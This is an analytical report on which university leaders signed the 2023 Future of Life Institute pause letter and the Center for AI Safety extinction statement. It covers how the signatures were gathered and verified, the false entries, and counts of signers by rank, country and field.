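# Academic leaders who signed the 2023 FLI and CAIS statements on AI

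## The two statements and who counts as an academic leader

In spring 2023, two American non-profits each published a text about the dangers of artificial intelligence and invited people to sign it. "Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter" is dated 22 March 2023 and appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released the "Statement on AI Risk", a single sentence, on 30 May 2023. News reports on both texts led with famous signers, mostly from the technology industry, but professors also signed, including some who ran part of a university. What we can infer about academic support from their signatures depends on what they agreed to and who counts as an academic leader.

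### The FLI letter

FLI was founded in 2014 and works on large-scale risks from technology. The March 2023 *Future of Life Institute Newsletter* (Akhil, 2023) covers nuclear weapons, biotechnology and climate change as well as AI. The letter is dated about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its newest language model. It reached the wider public a week after that date, and Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March. FLI had planned to release it later, but someone shared the embargoed text on social media, and false names got onto the list of signatories in the confusion.

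The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter of several hundred words, gives its reasons before making any request. It begins by claiming that AI systems able to compete with human intelligence can pose profound risks to society. It says that labs are in "an out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and that current systems are becoming competitive with humans at general tasks. It then asks four questions, about propaganda, the automation of jobs, nonhuman minds that might replace people, and the loss of control of civilisation. The letter holds that such decisions should not fall to "unelected tech leaders" and that developers should build powerful AI only once there is well-justified confidence that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. OpenAI had written that at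 some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the letter replies, "That point is now."

The letter then calls on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public, verifiable and include every key actor. If the labs cannot arrange it quickly, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The pause would apply only to the race towards ever larger models, not to AI development in general.

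It also asks for seven kinds of governance:

- regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power
- watermarking and other ways of tracing synthetic content and leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption

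Signing the FLI letter meant endorsing a lot at once. A law dean who wanted liability rules but thought the passage about nonhuman minds overblown could not sign only half of it. The letter's central term, "more powerful than GPT-4", was also imprecise. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (31 March 2023) responds to the complaint that nobody knows what the term means. It says that the total computation in a training run is a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gives no figure.

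FLI wrote in the same document, "Not all our signatories agree with us a hundred percent – that's OK," so it is unsafe to quote any one sentence of the letter as a particular signer's considered view. The call for a pause is harder for a signer to disown, because it appears in both the title and the line beneath it.

The signers are even less committed to FLI's later explanations. The FAQ opens with a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the signers' views. In it, FLI affirms its concern about discrimination and environmental damage, and Akhil lists bias and intellectual property theft among the reasons for a pause, but the letter mentions none of these. On 12 April, FLI published a paper of policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*. The letter's web page now links to it, but people who signed in March had not seen it.

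Hardly any of the signers helped write the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), its staff wrote it in consultation with the heads of several AI-focused organisations and with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Everyone else first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign, so almost every academic leader on the list could only accept or decline a finished text. Bengio and Russell, who both directed research centres, were exceptions, though it is unclear from FLI's account how much either of them changed the letter.

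### The CAIS statement

CAIS is a San Francisco non-profit directed by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Its stated mission is to reduce "societal-scale risk from AI" through research, field-building and advocacy. The statement it published is 22 words long: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The CAIS statement asks for no pause and no law. It gives no probability of extinction, no date and no account of how extinction would happen. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out on its release that it did not even specify the potential risks. A signer has to believe little more than that the danger is real enough to deserve serious effort. People who put the chance of extinction at one per cent or at fifty can therefore sign, as can both supporters and opponents of the FLI pause.

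Even the comparison with nuclear war is ambiguous. "Alongside" could mean that AI belongs on the same list of problems, or that it deserves the same rank on that list. Kevin Roose's New York Times report, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), took the stronger reading and used the phrase "on a par with". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) did the same, with a headline that puts the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The release also describes the signers as a historic coalition "establishing" extinction from AI as one of the world's most important problems, but this is CAIS's interpretation of the sentence they signed.

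David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he "initiated" the one-sentence CAIS statement. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described it as "written by the Center for AI Safety" in its newsletter the week after the release. Both accounts can be true if Krueger proposed a statement and CAIS drafted it, but neither shows who chose the word "extinction".

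The reasons for the brevity are better documented, because Hendrycks explained them to reporters. He told Roose that the short text was meant to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about particular risks or remedies. CAIS had decided against "a very large menu" of some 30 possible measures because a long list "dilutes the message". *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reports that he gave Fortune a similar reason, that with a longer statement "people might object to small details". The organisers first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and had just left Google. It then went to the major AI labs, where some employees signed. It is unknown whether any of these early readers changed the wording.

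Meyer suspected a less flattering reason for the CAIS statement's success: its lack of detail attracted executives, who could stress the power of their technology without limiting their own options. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had complained that the FLI letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he signed the CAIS statement, which didn't mention a pause. University deans have less money at stake, but their signatures also reveal little about what they would support next, because the statement committed them to little.

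The CAIS text has one advantage as evidence. It makes a single claim, so there is much less doubt about which part a signer meant to endorse. Some doubt remains, because Bruce Schneier (2023), who signed the statement, wrote in the blog post *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* two days after its release that he should "learn not to sign on to group statements".

CAIS also gave a different purpose for collecting names than FLI did. FLI wanted signatures to help pressure labs to act. The preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two aims: to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures take them seriously. Common knowledge means that people who hold a view also know that the others hold it. The list of names was therefore a large part of the point for CAIS, so exactly who signed matters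 more.

### Four ranks

An academic leader is a signatory who runs a university, a faculty, a department or a university research centre. A professor without such a post does not count, however eminent.

A *university head* runs the whole university. He or she typically controls the overall budget, chooses the senior managers, represents the university in public and answers to a governing board. The title is president, rector, chancellor or vice-chancellor depending on the country, and the same title can refer to different jobs. In Britain the vice-chancellor runs the university and the chancellor's role is ceremonial. At the University of California, a chancellor runs each campus and a president runs the whole system.

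A *dean* runs a faculty, school or college within a university, usually a group of related departments. Deans divide money among those departments and approve their appointments. One dean, Vassilis Plagianakos of the University of Thessaly in Greece, signed the FLI letter. His displayed title, the post and affiliation shown beside his name on the list, is "Professor of Computational Intelligence, Dean of the School of Science". It comes from a PDF of *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) that the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May 2023. The date matters because both lists changed after publication.

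A *department head* runs a single discipline, assigns teaching and manages the search for new faculty. In many American universities, professors take turns in the post for a few years each, so the head has limited power over colleagues who were recently equals and will be again. Michael Wellman signed the CAIS statement as "Professor & Chair of Computer Science and Engineering, University of Michigan". "Chair" can also mean a professorship endowed by a donor. Scott Aaronson's title on the same list, "Schlumberger Chair of Computer Science" at the University of Texas at Austin, refers to an endowed professorship and does not make him a department head.

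A *centre director* heads a research centre, institute or laboratory at a university or tied to one. David Haussler, another CAIS signer, is listed as "Professor and Director of the Genomics Institute, UC Santa Cruz". Directors set a research agenda, raise grants and manage the centre's staff, but they usually have little say over degrees or the careers of professors outside the centre. This rank is the most mixed of the four, because a centre may employ hundreds of people or consist of one professor's laboratory. Some centres also exist to study the dangers that the two texts describe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh signed the FLI letter as executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so his signature is better evidence of what specialists in catastrophic risk think than of what people who run universities think.

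Some signatories are hard to classify. The CAIS list describes Ya-Qin Zhang as "Professor and Dean, AIR, Tsinghua University", but AIR is a research institute, so he could be counted as either a dean or a centre director. Other entries omit the signatory's leadership post. FLI's PDF lists Bengio as "Founder and Scientific Director at Mila", the AI research institute in Montreal, but a copy of the CAIS list from October 2024 gives only "Professor of Computer Science, U. Montreal / Mila", so a search of that list for "director" would miss him.

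Presidents of learned societies and heads of institutes outside universities fall outside all four ranks because, although they may have great influence among scholars, those posts don't make them responsible for faculty or students. Nicholas Dirks signed the CAIS statement as president of the New York Academy of Sciences, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar signed it as president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Sonny Ramaswamy is president of the Northwest Commission on Colleges & Universities, which accredits universities but doesn't run them. Among the FLI signatories, Rachel Bronson was president of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine. Bart Selman, a Cornell professor, is listed as past president of AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers, a post that never gave him authority over a university.

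### Whose signature it is

A signature by someone in any of the four ranks is personal unless the institution says otherwise. The affiliation beside the name identifies the signer, as it would on a journal article. FLI invites readers of its page to show "your support" by adding "your own signature". A university could endorse either text only through an institutional act, such as a vote of its governing board or an official statement in its own name. A university head's signature is the easiest to mistake for such an endorsement, because speaking for the institution is part of the job, but a head who signs alone has not put the question to the board. Deans and department heads have an even weaker claim to speak for their colleagues, who may disagree with the statements.

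At Mila, personal signatures came close to an institutional one. Yoshua Bengio, its scientific director, and Valérie Pisano, its president and chief executive, both signed the FLI letter, and the institute publicised the signing on its website. But Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reports that Bengio co-signed on 29 March 2023, which is not the same as the institute deciding to sign.

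## How signatures were collected and checked

A dean's name on either list is evidence of support only if the dean put it there. FLI at first published names before checking them and removed false ones when somebody noticed them. CAIS published a name only after the person had confirmed it.

### FLI's invitations and open form

In *Why They're Worried*, a survey of early signers written for an MIT course, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report that FLI personally approached hundreds of leading researchers and people in industry, and had their signatures weeks before the letter came out. These are the most reliable names on the list because FLI had dealt with the signers directly.

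Other names came through a form on the letter's web page. Anyone with the link could fill it in, and at first the page displayed new names before FLI had confirmed them. The form was already working when the letter leaked, before the press embargo ended. Displaying unconfirmed names might have done little harm if the page had stayed private until the end of the embargo.

### The false names

Reports from that week name five people whose signatures were false: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Bill Gates, Chinese president Xi Jinping, Meta's then chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, and the rapper Ja Rule.

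*"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, Gorrell's article for the online magazine Pirate Wires, describes three signatures that appeared on FLI's list and were later removed. Altman's and Gates's names were at the top of the list before the embargo ended. Altman's was more surprising because he appeared to be asking his own company to stop work. Gorrell emailed FLI, and Anthony Aguirre, its vice-president and board secretary, replied that both signatures were fake. He added that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting "as soon as we were made aware of them". But Altman's name appeared again after the embargo ended, and Ja Rule's followed near the top of the list.

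Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* reports that Xi and LeCun were also impersonated. Xi's entry was easy to doubt because it misspelled his country as the "Poeple's Republic of China" and listed his foreign decorations. LeCun saw his name on the list and corrected the error himself, denying on Twitter that he had signed. Aguirre's wording suggests that outsiders also alerted FLI to the fake Altman and Gates signatures.

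In its FAQ of 31 March, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) blamed the leak for false signatures, writing that some people "were incorrectly and maliciously added" before it was ready to publish widely. That explains Gates's name and Altman's first appearance, but not Altman's second appearance or Ja Rule's name, which came after the embargo had ended and FLI had told a reporter that its vetting was tighter.

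LeCun, who was both a New York University professor and a Meta employee, is the only academic among the five, but a professorship alone does not make him an academic leader. Nobody seems to have documented a false signature in the name of a university head, dean, department head or centre director.

Fake signatures in the names of academic leaders were probably rare, even though FLI's first procedure would not have stopped them. A prankster has little reason to impersonate the head of a chemistry department, and all the known fakes used names that readers of the letter would recognise. But a fake department head might stay up for months, because hardly anyone except the real one would notice, while thousands of readers can spot a fake Xi Jinping within minutes.

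### The pause in displaying names

FLI then began checking signatures before publishing them, rather than after. In a notice above the list, it said it was still collecting signatures but "pausing their appearance on the letter" so that vetting could catch up. It gave high demand as the reason and did not mention the false names. Gorrell reported over 1,100 signatories when the notice went up, while Vice reported that more than 30,000 people had signed. If both figures are right, most of the signatures were not yet displayed.

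The notice also said that signatures "near the top of the list are all independently and directly verified". FLI seems to have made a broader claim to Vice, which reports that all signatories were "independently verified through direct communication". That cannot have been true of the whole list, which had just included a fake signature from Xi, but FLI may have been talking only about the prominent names in the article. In the FAQ, FLI returned to the narrower claim, writing that it had improved its process and that "all signatories that appear on top of the list are genuine". It didn't explain how the process had improved or where the top of the list ended.

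Without a stated cut-off, it is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute's assurance covers some of the academic leaders. In a copy of the list made during the pause, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell come first and second, so the assurance clearly covers them. Vassilis Plagianakos, the dean at the University of Thessaly, is about a hundred names down, and Gert Jervan, dean of the School of Information Technologies at Tallinn University of Technology, is about fifty places below him. On a list of more than a thousand names, either man might or might not count as near the top. There is no particular reason to doubt either signature.

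Errors and gaps in the same copy suggest that FLI did not read the remaining entries closely. One signer is listed only as "Jorel", an "Assitant professor" at the University of Caen. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, is listed as "Professor" with no subject or university, and the chief executive of Getty Images appears twice. FLI evidently printed what people typed, so "dean" beside a name means that the signer, or whoever filled in the form, wrote "dean".

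An August 2026 copy of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) letter page has a "Signature corrections" notice, which gives an email address for reporting signatures "added in error" and other concerns. People have to find their own names first, which is a lot to expect on a list of 31,810 signatures. That total is also well below the more than 50,000 that Struckman and Kupiec gave within two months of publication. Perhaps the larger number counted every submitted form and the smaller one only those FLI accepted, but neither source explains the difference.

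### How CAIS checked its signers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published its statement two months after FLI's trouble with signatures, and had set up an email check before the launch. Its first signers were prominent experts and staff at AI labs, many of whom it could reach personally. According to its press release, signatories "were verified through email confirmation or personal contact". The release doesn't give the number confirmed each way.

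A 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) page includes the public signature form. Signers enter their full name, work email address, title and affiliation, and can tick a box marked "I am an AI scientist". CAIS then emails them a link, and the signature counts only once they have followed it. If the link has expired, they reach a page on which CAIS apologises and calls confirmation important for "maintaining signatory integrity".

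At first, some real signatures failed to appear on CAIS's list, the opposite of FLI's early problem. Someone helping CAIS with the list described the difficulties in an online discussion soon after the release. Some signers had overlooked the confirmation message, so CAIS made it more noticeable and added a line to the form telling people to expect it. Other submissions looked doubtful and needed individual attention because, even with the email check, the team could not be sure that the address belonged to the person named.

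The helper also said that confirming an address was not enough to be listed. CAIS published only signers above a certain level of prominence, reasoning that the statement would have "greater authority" if every name on it was noteworthy. The helper did not define that level. It can't have been very high for academics, since the list includes many assistant professors, so a dean or department head who signed and confirmed would almost certainly have been listed. But CAIS left out an unknown number of less prominent signers, so academic leaders probably make up a larger share of the published list than of everyone who signed.

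Deciding who met the bar took time, and one supporter complained that CAIS appeared to have added no names since at least the day before the announcement. He said that if he persuaded somebody well known in a field to sign, that person would be frustrated not to find their name on the list. One person had already told him that the signatories were impressive but the organisation running the list seemed untrustworthy. He also thought that academics would gain more from learning who had signed at their own university than from seeing Geoffrey Hinton's name. The helper replied that some names had been added since the launch and the rest would follow within days, and conceded that CAIS should perhaps have hired more people. The supporter accepted that additions were under way but still thought attention would fade before the list caught up.

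He had a point about timing, since a statement like this gets most of its press coverage in its first days. But a list that adds names slowly is much easier to study later than one that briefly included a fake signature from Xi Jinping. Some people who had already signed will be missing from a launch-day copy but will appear in a later one.

### "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures"

CAIS sorts its signers into two categories, "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". It has no separate category for university leaders, and the division between the two is sometimes unexpected. In the October 2024 copy of the list, Michael Wellman, who chaired computer science and engineering at Michigan, is labeled an AI scientist, but Mehran Sahami, who chaired computer science at Stanford, is under "Other Notable Figures". A director of marketing science at Meta is labeled an AI scientist, but OpenAI's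 chief technology officer, Mira Murati, is not. A few people, including the Columbia engineer Yannis Tsividis, have no label.

The tick box on the form may explain some of the labels. If CAIS followed it, the labels reflect whether signers thought of themselves as AI scientists, and a department chair who works on computing education might well leave the box empty. CAIS may also have assigned some labels itself, especially for people it approached personally. Either way, academic leaders appear in both categories, so the labels don't help in finding them.

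### FLI's later scheme

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now describes a more thorough procedure than the one it had in March 2023. According to a notice on its signatory pages, every published signature goes through email verification, filters for spam and duplicates, and review by a member of FLI's data vetting team. Some signatures are also marked "verified", which means that FLI has been in direct contact with the person, that the person's public declaration of having signed is available online, or both.

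The Future of Life Institute also uses this scheme for other letters. The notice on the pause letter's page, in a copy from March 2026, has the same wording as the notice shown with the signatories of the institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016) and of its letter on research priorities for AI.

The notice's starting date is harder to establish. The Future of Life Institute's (2016) signatory page for the research priorities letter dates from February 2016, but FLI could have added the notice at any time since. The earliest known copy with the notice lists a June 2025 letter as its newest related item. FLI published another letter that September, so the notice was probably up by the summer of 2025. It may be much older.

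FLI's notice covers "all published signatures", which on a plain reading includes those from March 2023. But FLI doesn't mention later emailing the people who signed in the first days, and some of them would have changed jobs and addresses by 2025. A "verified" mark beside a dean's name would be good evidence that the dean signed. Without the mark, an early entry may have had only the check FLI used at the time.

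### What the checks catch and miss

| Check | Catches | Can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Removal after a complaint (FLI at launch) | Fake signatures of famous people | Fakes of people whom few readers know |
| Confirmed work email (CAIS) | Strangers who type in somebody else's name | Colleagues or assistants with access to the mailbox |
| Personal contact (both) | Nearly all impersonation | Mistakes in the title |
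| Review by staff (FLI later) | Jokes and implausible entries | Plausible fakes |
| Public declaration (FLI later) | Impersonation, with proof that anyone can look up | Real signers who never mentioned it in public |

For most professors, a reply from a university address is strong evidence that the right person signed. The risk that someone else replied is probably small, but it is greatest for university heads, whose official email often goes through an office.

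Proof of a signer's identity doesn't show how much of the text they accepted. Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signers of the FLI letter, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told them that he had "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer, who was anonymous, had not read the whole letter. Both were real people who had signed, so they would have passed every check in the table. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common such signers were.

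Titles are the other weak point, and a more serious one for counting academic leaders. Both organisations asked signers to describe themselves, and neither mentions checking the titles against university records. Titles also go out of date. The October 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety's list gives David Krueger as an assistant professor at Cambridge, but he later gave evidence to Canada's parliament as a professor in Montreal. A department chair whose term ended a month after signing would still be listed as chair until someone edited the entry.

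Organisers can identify signers somewhat better by using ORCID, a registry that gives each researcher a permanent identifier. The Leiden Declaration's *Sign the Declaration* page, from 2026, lets researchers sign this way. The page fills in the affiliation from the latest public job or education entry in the researcher's ORCID profile, and the signature carries a badge linking to that profile. Readers can then tell apart two people with the same name and see where each has worked. But researchers can enter their own jobs in ORCID, and many never add a term as dean or head of department. To confirm that a signer held such a post on the day of signing, readers still have to check the university's own pages from that time.

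## How many academic leaders signed, and what posts they held

An early copy of the FLI list has 33 academic leaders, and a late copy of the CAIS list has 19. Five people are in both groups, which makes 47 in all. Most of them direct research centres, and none is a sitting university head. The real numbers are higher, because the FLI copy covers only the letter's first days and the CAIS list often leaves out leadership posts.

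### The two copies

The FLI count uses *List of Signatories in the Letter*, an undated blog post that reproduces 1,377 numbered entries. The number of entries places the copy in the last days of March 2023, since Fortune reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* gave more than 1,800 by 31 March. The blog's owner could have added or dropped names, but roughly the first 220 entries match, almost line for line, a copy of the Future of Life Institute page that somebody posted to an online group while FLI was not displaying new names.

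The blog's copy has about 1,350 signers, allowing for at least 28 people who appear twice. That is around 4% of the 31,810 signatures the Future of Life Institute reported in August 2026. A rector who signed in mid-April would not be counted.

The CAIS count is based on the Center for AI Safety's own page as of 4 October 2024, which listed about 690 names. The page ended in a "Show More" button, so this list may be incomplete too.

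### Rules and totals

Each person counts once, at the highest rank in their displayed title. The count excludes deputies, former heads, emeritus directors, and "research directors" at bodies such as France's CNRS, where the phrase is a grade for senior scientists. In the table, the first figure covers clear cases and the figure in brackets adds borderline ones.

| Rank | FLI letter, late March 2023 | CAIS statement, October 2024 |
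| --- | --- | --- |
| University heads | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Deans | 4 (5) | 1 (1) |
| Department heads | 5 (7) | 3 (4) |
| Centre directors | 24 (33) | 15 (24) |
| All academic leaders | 33 (45) | 19 (29) |
| All signers on the copy (approximate) | 1,350 | 690 |

The borderline cases are numerous enough to matter, and another reader might sort some of them differently:

- **Institutes outside universities.** On the FLI list, Carles Sierra directs an AI institute of the Spanish National Research Council, Mateo Valero directs the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, and Kamal Das is a dean at the Wadhwani Institute of Technology and Policy. On the CAIS list, Yi Zeng directs a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
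- **Programmes, initiatives and consortia.** These include Francesc Subirada, Jesse Senechal and Peter Asaro on the FLI list, and Sinan Aral, Andrew Revkin, Jeff Sebo, Edward Wittenstein, Norman Sadeh and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the CAIS list.
- **Doctoral training.** Elizabeth Black of King's College London and Markus Krötzsch of TU Dresden, both on the FLI list, direct schemes that train researchers.
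- **Small or unclear units.** On the FLI list, Gianluca Bontempi co-heads a research group, Lars Kai Hansen heads a section, Peter Stone is "Director of Robotics" at Texas, and Marco Dorigo is "AI lab Research Director" in Brussels. On the CAIS list, Frank Hutter heads Freiburg's unit in a European research network, Linda MacDonald Glenn is founding director of an ethics centre with no university named, and Martin Hilbert is "Chair Computational Social Science" at UC Davis, which could mean several things.

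With or without these people, academic leaders are a small minority of the signers, between 2% and 5% on either list.

### The most senior signers

The closest posts to university head on the FLI copy are two vice-presidencies, held by Pierre Boulet, who is responsible for digital infrastructure at the University of Lille, and Aleksandra Przegalinska of Kozminski University in Warsaw. Both posts are probably more senior than a deanship, but neither holder runs the university, so they are not in the table. The CAIS list includes Nicholas Dirks, who was chancellor of UC Berkeley until 2017, and Martha Minow, who was dean of Harvard Law School until the same year.

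Two of the four FLI deans, Vassilis Plagianakos in Thessaly and Gert Jervan in Tallinn, run faculties of science and information technology. The other two are both at Western University in Ontario. Matt Davison is dean of science, and Nick Harney's entry gives only "Dean". Western's chief digital information officer, Mark Daley, also signed. Three senior managers from one university is a lot for such a short list. Colleagues may have passed the letter around, but there is no record of that.

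Ya-Qin Zhang is the only signatory listed as a dean in the October 2024 copy of the CAIS statement, and his unit at Tsinghua University is a research institute rather than an ordinary faculty.

The five department heads on the FLI copy are Michael Wellman (computer science and engineering, Michigan), Frits Vaandrager (software science, Radboud University), João Leite (computer science, NOVA University Lisbon), Priyamvada Natarajan (astronomy, Yale) and Michael King (bioethics, Otago). Wellman also signed the CAIS statement as chair. The other two department heads who signed it are Mehran Sahami, chair of computer science at Stanford, and Vernon Louw, head of clinical haematology at the University of Cape Town.

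### The centre directors

Eleven of the 24 centre directors on the FLI copy work in AI or computing:

- Yoshua Bengio and Valérie Pisano at Mila
- Stuart Russell at Berkeley's Center for Intelligent Systems, and Mark Nitzberg at its Center for Human-Compatible AI
- Rada Mihalcea at the Michigan AI Lab
- Luc De Raedt at KU Leuven's Institute for AI
- Vincent Conitzer at the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab
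- Luís Caires at NOVA's computer science laboratory
- The Anh Han at Teesside's Centre for Digital Innovation
- Paulo Esteves-Veríssimo at a cybersecurity centre at KAUST in Saudi Arabia
- Soheil Human at the Sustainable Computing Lab in Vienna

Seven more run centres concerned with ethics, policy or society. Gillian Hadfield directs the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society in Toronto, and Danielle Allen directs Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics. The others are Ó hÉigeartaigh at Cambridge, James Maclaurin at Otago, Albert Sabater at Girona, Nathanael Fast at the University of Southern California and Janna Anderson at Elon University.

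The remaining six lead centres or laboratories further from the subject. George Helou runs IPAC, an astronomy centre at Caltech, and John Tsang runs an immunology centre at Yale. Degui Zhi directs a centre for AI and genome informatics in Houston, Seán McGarraghy directs one for business analytics in Dublin, and Marek Oziewicz directs one for climate literacy in Minnesota. Ilya Vinnikov heads a neurobiology laboratory in Shanghai.

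Four of the 15 centre directors on the CAIS list also appear as directors on the FLI copy: Pisano, Nitzberg, Han and Anderson. The other 11 are:

- David Haussler (Genomics Institute, UC Santa Cruz)
- Alice Oh (MARS AI Research Center, KAIST, South Korea)
- Sarah Kreps (Tech Policy Institute, Cornell)
- Eva Vivalt (Global Priorities Institute, Oxford)
- Eric Alm (Center for Microbiome Informatics and Therapeutics, MIT)
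- Nathaniel Osgood (an epidemiology laboratory, Saskatchewan)
- Daniel Gardner (Laboratory of Neuroinformatics, Weill Cornell)
- Peter Kuznick (Nuclear Studies Institute, American University)
- Constantinos Koutsojannis (a health physics laboratory, Patras)
- Mary-Anne Williams (Business AI Lab, University of New South Wales)
- Ersin Uzun (Global Cybersecurity Institute, Rochester Institute of Technology)

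A copy of the Center for AI Safety's page from 31 May 2023, the day after the release, lists about 375 names, including only nine academic leaders. That is fewer than half the number on the later copy, because Sahami, Oh, Uzun and seven others were added afterwards.

### Leaders who signed both, and the titles that went missing

Twelve of the 33 leaders on the FLI copy also signed the CAIS statement. None of the four deans did. Here are the posts that each list gives for the twelve:

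| Signer | On the FLI list | On the CAIS list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio | Founder and scientific director, Mila | Professor |
| Stuart Russell | Professor and centre director, Berkeley | Professor |
| Gillian Hadfield | Professor and institute director, Toronto | Professor |
| Vincent Conitzer | Professor and laboratory director | Professor |
| Nathanael Fast | Executive director of a centre, USC | Associate professor |
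| Priyamvada Natarajan | Professor and department chair, Yale | Professor |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Executive director of a centre, Cambridge | Director of a research programme, Cambridge |
| Michael Wellman | Professor and department chair, Michigan | Same |
| Valérie Pisano | President and chief executive, Mila | Chief executive, Mila |
| Mark Nitzberg | Executive director of a centre, Berkeley | Same |
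| The Anh Han | Professor and centre lead, Teesside | Same |
| Janna Anderson | Executive director of a centre, Elon | Professor and director of the same centre |

The CAIS statement lists the first six without their leadership posts. They probably typed less into the CAIS form, or CAIS shortened what they typed. It is very unlikely that all six had stepped down, because the shorter titles already appear in a copy of the CAIS page from 31 May 2023, only two months after the FLI letter. A January 2026 copy still lists Bengio, Russell and Hadfield only as professors.

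Going by displayed titles alone, the CAIS statement had 19 academic leaders among its signatories, 15 of them centre directors. Counting the posts that Bengio, Russell, Hadfield and Conitzer held but did not list raises the total to 23 and the number of centre directors to 19. Counting Fast and Natarajan as well gives a total of 25, including 20 centre directors and four department heads, which is about a third more than the count from displayed titles.

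Even 25 is too low, because this correction works only for people who signed both texts. Excluding Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose post changed, the CAIS list shows the leadership posts of five of the other 11. If the list were equally incomplete for everybody else, the true total would be around 40. That estimate is rough, since it rests on 11 people, several of whom are so well known that they hardly needed a second title, but it is better than 19.

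The FLI list also omits some titles, though apparently less often than the CAIS list. The CAIS list includes Hutter's Freiburg unit beside his name, while the FLI copy describes him only as "Professor of Computer Science".

### The Oxford signers

The October 2024 copy of the CAIS statement lists 18 signatories with an Oxford affiliation, up from 11 on 31 May 2023, but few appear to be part of the university's leadership. Three of the 18 also list another university: Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon), Vivalt (Toronto) and the writer Brian Christian (Berkeley). The others include the philosophers Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, the machine learning researchers Michael Osborne and Philip Torr, and the law professor John Armour.

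Vivalt is the only one of the 18 whose displayed title shows an academic leadership post. Ian Shipsey is listed as "Henry Moseley Professor of Physics", but he was also head of Oxford's physics department when he signed. Comparing the two lists would not have identified him, because he isn't on the FLI copy. Finding every such case would require checking several hundred professors against their universities' records from 2023.

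Eighteen people is also a tiny fraction of Oxford's thousands of academic staff. The figure shows that the statement circulated well in certain departments, but not what Oxford's academics as a whole thought.

### Countries and fields

The FLI leaders are more spread out geographically. Thirteen of the 33 work in the United States and five in Canada, with two each in Britain, Portugal and New Zealand. The other nine are in nine different countries, from Estonia to Saudi Arabia. On the CAIS list, ten of the 19 are in the United States, two are in Britain and two in Canada, and China, South Korea, Australia, South Africa and Greece have one each. (Vivalt counts under Britain, where her institute was.)

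The biggest difference is in continental Europe, which has eight leaders on the FLI copy and one on the CAIS copy. Lack of interest there probably doesn't explain this, since many ordinary professors from continental Europe signed the CAIS statement. With numbers this small, a few invitations or omitted titles could account for the difference.

About half of the leaders on each list work in computing and AI, 16 of 33 for FLI and nine of 19 for CAIS. People who run AI laboratories are well represented. Six leaders on the CAIS list work in medicine and the life sciences, compared with three on the longer FLI copy. Roughly half of the 47 leaders are not AI experts, so a count limited to AI experts would miss people such as Louw and Haussler.

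### Why the FLI figure can't be scaled up

The early list is a bad basis for estimating how many academic leaders signed in total, because it was not in random order. It has 33 academic leaders among about 1,350 signers, which would scale up to almost 800 among all 31,810 signatures. Professors and chief executives are concentrated in its first 500 entries, and so are 26 of the 33 leaders. The last clear case, Fast, is number 815. The 562 entries after him are mostly students, software engineers, retired people and signers who gave no occupation.

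The full list might contain only a few dozen more leaders if the later signatures resemble those at the bottom of the early copy, or hundreds more if FLI kept attracting deans and directors through April. The number of university heads is also uncertain. None appear in the first 1,377 entries. Since FLI placed its prominent signers near the top, this is decent evidence that it did not recruit any before the launch, but much weaker evidence about the 30,000 signatures that followed.

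### A statement that university heads did sign

University heads do sign public statements about AI. Elon University, in North Carolina, organised a statement on higher education and AI whose signatories include, by the university's count, 11 university presidents and chancellors and more than 120 researchers and faculty members. They include presidents Jonathan Alger of James Madison University and Lisa Freeman of Northern Illinois University, and chancellor Nancy Cantor of Rutgers University-Newark. Leaders of American college associations also signed.

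The figure of 11 is slightly too high to compare with the zeros in the table, because it includes Stephen Higgs, chancellor of the University of Otago. In New Zealand, as in Britain, the chancellor does not run the university, so at most ten of the 11 are university heads in the sense used for the FLI and CAIS lists.

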